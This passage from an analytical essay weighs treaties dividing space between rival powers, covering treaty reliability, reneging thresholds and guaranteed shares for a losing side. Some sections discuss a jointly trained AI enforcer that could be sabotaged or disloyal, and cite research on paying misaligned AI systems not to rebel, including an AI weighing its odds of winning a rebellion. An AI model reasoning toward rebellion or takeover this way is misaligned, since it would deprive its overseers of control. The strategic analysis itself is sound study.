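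Modern AI systems are far harder to read than a short program. Leskelä describes one possible solution, a jointly built AI arbitrator with far more computing power than any party, which would verify promises without punishing anyone. It would have to keep growing as the parties grew, and the benefit might not justify the resources. The arbitrator could also fail to understand the parties despite its superior intelligence. Leskelä notes that humans, with 86 billion neurons each, had spent years trying to understand a worm with 302 and had mostly failed.

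The AI 2040 plan expresses the hope that billions of AI researchers will eventually design systems with mathematically provable properties. Forethought also expects provably secure AI to be possible one day. Neither has shown how to build such systems, and a treaty signed before the pause would have to rely on whatever checks existed at the time.

### Letting AI systems make the deal

*Freeing Thucydides*, a July 2026 essay, is more optimistic. It argues that competition for control of the future will probably end either with one actor outgrowing the rest or with the rivals using AI systems to negotiate a settlement in which they all give up military power and an AI enforcer takes over. The American states are a partial precedent, since they gave control of military force to a federal government they had created.

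People wouldn't need to understand the details of the settlement, but the AI systems would have to be able to construct it, and their owners would have to trust them. According to the essay, opposed goals wouldn't prevent a deal, since even parties that wanted incompatible things would prefer a lottery weighted by their strength to a destructive war. The exception is a party that values its rival's losses for their own sake, because the destruction would be part of the war's appeal.

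According to the essay, the plan could fail if governments banned their AI systems from bargaining, though leaders could get around most bans by negotiating directly or using other systems. Verification is a more serious problem. Examining an AI's internal parameters doesn't show how it will behave, one side could subtly sabotage a jointly trained successor, and every tool for checking an AI must also be checked.

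The essay replies that the parties need only enough verification to make the deal better than the alternative. They could train the enforcer together, inspect each other's systems and keep the enforcer in joint custody. For some governments, enough verification could be well short of proof. In Moorhouse's insurance model, a cautious power facing an even race should accept half of space if it thinks the enforcer is at least 54% likely to be loyal, even if a disloyal one would leave it with almost nothing.

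A settlement might also take too long to reach. The essay acknowledges that designing deals and building trust could be slow, and that one actor might gain a decisive advantage in the meantime. One reader warned that as the stakes rise, the fear of losing might become intolerable and start a war before anyone can agree. The same reader asked whether AI would improve coordination faster than it increased the risk that somebody takes everything. The case for relying on a settlement depends on the answer, but the essay doesn't estimate either speed.

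Even a successful settlement would only prevent power gained after signing from changing the shares. According to the essay, the distribution of military power at the time of negotiation would determine the outcome. If the AI systems were loyal to particular leaders, those leaders could divide everything among themselves and permanently exclude everyone else. Rivals who expected to bargain in 2035 would also have good reason to become as powerful as possible by then.

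According to the essay, small agreements are likely to grow quickly into comprehensive ones. If so, the parties could begin with a limited treaty on chips or the solar system and test the enforcer before trusting it with the galaxies. But the terms of that first treaty could shape everything that followed, so a country that signed it might find it had accepted the basis of a permanent settlement.

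### If somebody can enforce it, is the division redundant?

Dividing space in advance seems either unnecessary or useless, depending on whether engineers could build an enforcer able to protect B's half from a much stronger A. Such an enforcer could also stop A from launching ships during the pause and guarantee B an equal voice when the deliberation ended, so the parties could leave space undivided until they knew more. Without one, an advance division would fail once A pulled far enough ahead.

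This objection succeeds against anyone who treats an early division as a substitute for enforcement. But an enforcer has to know which division to enforce, and while the formula for the shares stays open, the parties will compete over whatever might count as a claim. They would therefore still have to fix either the shares or a formula that nobody could influence at the start.

A division can also make the enforcer's job easier by reducing what a cheat can gain. Suppose A could secretly break the growth limits and raise its chance of winning from 50% to 80%. With no division, it might leave the pause with 80% of space instead of 50%, a gain of 30 percentage points. If being caught were equivalent to losing 20 points, cheating would be worthwhile unless inspectors had at least a 60% chance of catching it. With a division that had a 50% chance of surviving A's demands, the expected gain would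 fall to 15 points, and a 43% chance of detection would be enough to deter A.

The division also gives A a definite share that it could forfeit as a penalty. But this reasoning doesn't apply to a party that could gain a decisive advantage by cheating, because it could then ignore both the division and the penalty. Inspectors would therefore still have to catch nearly every serious attempt.

Another reply is that ship launches may be easier to detect than AI research. To enforce a ban on dangerous AI, inspectors have to find hidden chips and also new algorithms that make a small number of chips more useful. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines chip tracking with separate bans on dangerous research. A fleet bound for other galaxies would be much harder to hide. On Armstrong and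 Sandberg's figures, launching just one of their fusion probes at 80% of light speed would take as much energy as humanity now uses in several years. Inspectors might therefore stop anyone from seizing distant galaxies early even if they couldn't stop secret AI research.

But they might not be able to enforce the division after the pause, when launches would be legal and A might be strong enough to ignore them. They might also miss the preparations. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes how a nation with existing mines and factories in space could expand them slowly and stealthily until it reached a critical mass. For much of that time, the growth would look like ordinary industry.

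Slower launches to nearby stars would be easier to hide. A one-kilogram craft travelling at a tenth of light speed would need about ten days' output from a one-gigawatt power station, assuming the launcher was 50% efficient. It could reach the nearest star in about 43 years. A self-replicating machine on board would then have the rest of a 10,000-year pause to build an industry there. Inspectors would have to watch the nearby stars as well as the launch sites, although a swarm of collectors large enough to capture much of a star's light would visibly dim the star.

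## Whether a weakly enforced division is worth making

If inspectors might miss a one-kilogram probe, they can't guarantee a treaty dividing galaxies, but an unreliable treaty may still be better than none. Forethought points out that if a deal is attractive enough, both sides can accept some risk that it fails. How much risk they can accept depends on what they would lose if it failed. The estimates below extend Moorhouse's insurance example to this question and are not Forethought's.

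### How reliable the treaty has to be

On that example's logarithmic scale, winning all 10,000 units is worth 4 and being left with 1 unit is worth 0, so an even race between the two powers is worth 2 to each. A secure half is worth 3.7.

Suppose the two powers agree on an equal split that has only a 50% chance of holding, and that if it fails they go back to the original race. The agreement is worth 2.85, halfway between 3.7 for a split that holds and 2 for the race. Its certainty equivalent is about 707 units, compared with 100 for the race alone. Even with a 10% chance of holding, the agreement would have a certainty equivalent of 148 units, so a power that loses nothing when the agreement fails should always sign.

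But a power that trusts the treaty may spend less on weapons and AI. If the treaty then fails, the power will be in a worse position than if it had never signed. In the worst case it is certain to lose and ends up with 1 unit. A treaty with probability *q* of holding is then worth 3.7*q*, which is more than 2 only if *q* is above about 54%. The table shows some cases in between.

| Trusting side's chance of winning if the treaty fails | Chance of holding that makes signing worthwhile |
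|---|---|
| 50% (it kept its guard up) | Any |
| 40% | Above 19% |
| 25% | Above 37% |
| None | Above 54% |

Less cautious parties need a more reliable treaty. In the worst case, a power that values resources by their square root should sign only if the treaty has at least a 71% chance of holding. A power that values resources linearly shouldn't sign unless the race would be destructive. If racing would destroy a tenth of the prize, that power would need the treaty to have at least a 90% chance of holding.

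States sometimes keep arming even after they receive a promise of protection. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, President Biden pledged to "defend every inch of NATO territory". *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, from the University of California's conflict research institute IGCC, recounts that Poland still raised its military budget by 60% and asked to host American nuclear weapons, and Latvia brought back compulsory military training. A signatory that behaved like Poland would lose little if a division of space collapsed, but if both signatories keep arming, the treaty does nothing to slow the arms race. The treaty has to be more reliable the more the signatories cut back on arms because of it.

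The record of military alliances gives a rough idea of how often states keep important promises. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) found that states honour their alliance commitments in war about 75% of the time, well above 54%. FFI, the Norwegian defence research institute, reported in 2023 that recent studies find a low rate. Both findings may be too pessimistic. Attackers tend to avoid countries whose allies they expect to fight, so wars mostly test the weaker alliances.

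A division of space would need to survive many more tests than most alliances do. If it had a 75% chance of surviving each serious crisis, it would have a 56% chance of surviving two and a 42% chance of surviving three. For it to have a 54% chance of lasting 10,000 years, its annual risk of collapse could be no more than about one in 16,000.

### When breaking the treaty pays

Whether the treaty holds depends partly on what each side would gain by breaking it. Suppose a power holds 5,000 of 10,000 units and could fight for the rest, ending up with all of them if it wins and 1 if it loses. If it values units logarithmically, it should renege only if its chance of winning exceeds about 92%. With square-root values the threshold is 70%, and with linear values it is 50%. Each kind of power would have refused an equal split above the same threshold, because the alternative was the same gamble.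 So the values that make a power more willing to accept a division also make it more likely to keep it.

This assumes that a failed attempt would be ruinous. If the loser kept 1,000 units, a power with logarithmic utility would fight if it had at least a 70% chance of winning. If it would keep its 5,000 even after failing, any chance of success would justify an attempt. A secret launch that a government could blame on a rogue company is therefore more tempting than a war, and the other side needs a way to impose substantial losses when such a launch fails.

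A power with a decisive strategic advantage would exceed all of these thresholds. Moorhouse's example assumes that one side will gain such an advantage if the race continues, so a treaty that doesn't slow the race will eventually fail, however cautious the two powers are. The 50% chance in the first calculation has to come from something that might keep both sides' odds below 92%, such as growth limits or hostages.

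Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) finds a similar rule for a different bargain, in which people pay AI systems that have the wrong goals not to rebel. One such AI values *w* dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01*w*), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. If it thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning the universe and there is a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise, it would cooperate for about $394. In general, the AI will accept some payment as long as it thinks people are more likely to pay than it is to win. The bargain stops working once the AI is almost sure of winning.

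The essay also describes how too much risk aversion can cause trouble. An even more risk-averse AI might steal $10 with a 99% chance of success and give up a 51% chance of $394. A cautious state that doubted the treaty might grab a few useful asteroids now rather than wait for the galaxies it was promised.

### Would states stay satisfied with half?

Forethought assumes that great powers value resources logarithmically, but nobody has evidence of how a state would value its second billion galaxies. The closest historical case may be the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons and its factories made roughly half of the world's manufactured goods. Some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, thought it should threaten the Soviet Union with war to bring nuclear weapons under international control, but it did not try to conquer its rival. This restraint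 could mean that Americans were content with what they had. However, the United States had only about 50 bombs in 1948 and could not count on winning, and even a state that valued resources linearly would have held back if its odds were poor.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warnings about superintelligence, gives another reason to distrust this kind of evidence in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He points out that people who seem to have no wish to rule the universe have never had the chance. A state's behaviour at small stakes could also make it look bolder than it would be at large ones. Forethought describes an agent that is almost indifferent between a guaranteed $1,000 and a coin toss that pays $2,001, but would take a 51% chance of about $4 million over a 50% chance of the universe.

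States' values might also change during the pause. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that very rich people may turn to the wants with the most slowly diminishing returns, since they have already satisfied the others. Reflection with the help of superintelligence might also persuade more people that every galaxy counts equally. A government that was cautious when it signed could then become linear, which would lower its threshold for reneging from 92% to 50%.

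This supports bargaining early, while moderate shares still satisfy most people. But it also means the long reflection could weaken the treaty that protects it.

### A small share for the loser

If an equal split is too much to ask of a winner, the parties could at least guarantee the loser a small share. In Moorhouse's example, a 1% share gives the loser 100 units and leaves the winner 9,900. The winner's value falls from 4 to about 3.996, while the loser's rises from 0 to 2. (In natural logarithms, the winner loses 0.01 and the loser gains 4.6.) The first 1% gives the loser more than half of what it would gain from an equal split.

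The winner also has less reason to attack a small share. The table shows how sure of victory the winner would have to be before risking everything to take the rest.

| Share guaranteed to the weaker side | Value to the weaker side | Stronger side attacks above these odds (logarithmic values) | Stronger side attacks above these odds (linear values) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.7 | 92% | 50% |
| 10% | 3 | 98.9% | 90% |
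| 1% | 2 | 99.9% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 99.99% | 99.9% |

Even a power that values resources linearly would leave the weaker side its 1% unless it was 99% sure of winning. But this holds only if the weaker side could still ruin an attacker, perhaps with nuclear weapons. If it couldn't, the stronger side would lose little from a failed attack, so it would be willing to attack at lower odds than those in the table.

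Before the race, when either power might lose, reliably guaranteeing the loser 1% would raise the certainty equivalent of racing from 100 units to 995, compared with 707 for an equal split that has a 50% chance of holding. The guarantee would need only an 85% chance of holding to match the equal split.

The parties could also combine them by agreeing to an equal split and promising that whoever breaks it will leave the other side 1%. If the 1% promise held, a side that had lowered its guard would keep 100 units when the treaty failed, the same amount the original race was worth to it. It could then sign no matter how likely the equal split was to fail.

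### Would a winner really spare it?

Yudkowsky argues that an agent that could easily give something away won't do so unless it also wants to. A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose only about one part in 2.2 billion of the sunlight by leaving a gap for the Earth. But $77 is about the same fraction of the $170 billion held by Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods billionaire, and he doesn't send that amount to a stranger.

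The argument is convincing for a winner that cares about nobody else, but most states care a little. Rich countries have given roughly 0.3% of their national income in foreign aid for decades, and the same fraction of Ord's 20 billion galaxies would be 60 million. If a winner has logarithmic values and cares about the loser's welfare 1% as much as its own, its best choice is to leave the loser about 1%. It would choose an equal split only if it cared about both equally. But governments also give aid to gain influence, and a winner with no rivals would have less reason to do so. It might also spend the loser's share on whatever it thought was good for the loser.

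Native American landholdings show that a small share can shrink and still survive. Tribes held about 138 million acres in 1887, when Congress began breaking up their reservations into private plots. By 1934 they had 48 million. Congress then ended the policy, and today the government holds about 56 million acres in trust for tribes and their members, roughly 2.5% of the country's land. The United States could have taken it all. But much of what remained was land that settlers didn't want, such as dry pasture, and there might be no galaxies that stronger groups don't want. Groups that lost power would be safer once they had settled their galaxies, because distance would make them harder to dislodge.

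A selfish winner might also want something from the loser. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) applies three ideas from economics to a superintelligence that cares nothing for people. If people can flee to a rival AI, an AI that robs them of everything loses its future income. If they can't flee, a patient AI still takes only part of what they produce, so that they keep producing. Even an AI with no long-term interest in people may have to pay them before they produce goods, because they can refuse to make more than they need to survive. In Thompson's model, the worst result occurs only if the AI is shortsighted and people can neither punish it nor escape it.

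These incentives might protect the loser's workers but not its galaxies, because an empty galaxy doesn't produce less when its owner is unhappy, and the winner could use it with its own machines. Yudkowsky similarly argues that trade can benefit a weak country without guaranteeing that its people will produce more from their land than a conqueror would.

The winner might also think it dangerous to leave the loser a share. Forethought gives the example of Alice, who doesn't care about animals and threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob, who does, gives her resources. On views that count terrible things more heavily than good ones, someone who carried out such threats with a small fraction of resources could cancel most of the future's value. A winner who held such a view might refuse to leave a hostile loser even 1%, or insist on policing how the loser used it.

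### Promises that nobody can enforce

A winner might also leave the loser its share because it had promised to. Suppose it held half of the total and was certain of victory. Breaking the treaty would double its resources, so a winner with logarithmic values would keep the treaty only if it cared enough about its word to give up half of what it could own. If it had promised to leave the loser 1%, it would have to give up only 1%. Many governments have kept promises that required the smaller sacrifice, but few have kept promises that required the larger one.

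A winner that no longer needs anyone's cooperation has less reason to protect its reputation. It may still want its own citizens and companies to believe its promises, and they would notice if it cheated a foreign partner. The two powers could build trust beforehand by making and keeping many small agreements, as Forethought suggests people should do with AI systems. However, keeping promises when little is at stake is weak evidence that a state would keep one when billions of galaxies are at stake.

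Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, suggests that powerful beings elsewhere may have norms, and that we may have selfish as well as moral reasons to follow them. If so, even a power that controlled the whole Earth might have a reputation to protect. But nobody knows whether such beings exist or whether they would care about a treaty between America and China.

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can sometimes withdraw from a treaty because circumstances have changed fundamentally, but not if the treaty establishes a boundary. A division that drew borders between galaxies might therefore be a little harder to renounce lawfully than one that only promised fractions.

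Domestic courts can also hold a government to its promises, although they may act too late. In 1868 the United States promised the Sioux a reservation that included the Black Hills. Prospectors found gold there a few years later, and in 1877 Congress took the land. The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that the government owed compensation, which came to about $106 million with interest. The Sioux refused the money because they wanted the hills back. American courts generally let Congress override a treaty by passing a later law, so a determined government could override an agreement on galaxies in the same way. IGCC questions whether democracies deserve their reputation for honouring alliances more often than other states do.

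A broken treaty could still influence the deal that replaces it. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* suggests that compromises tend to reflect each side's chance of winning if they kept fighting. If A's chance had risen to 80%, a compromise on that basis would give it 8,000 of the 10,000 units. But with logarithmic values, A would accept anything above 1,585 units rather than keep fighting, and B anything above 6. They could settle on almost any split that meets both minimums, and an equal split would have the advantage that both had already agreed to it.

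The old terms would matter less to powers with linear values. At the same odds in Fearon's model, A ends up with 70% to 90% of the total. B would lose its equal share but could still cite the original split when arguing for 30% instead of 10%. That argument would be more persuasive to A's citizens and to other countries if they thought the original division was fair. If two governments had divided the galaxies only between themselves, few outsiders would object when one took the other's half.
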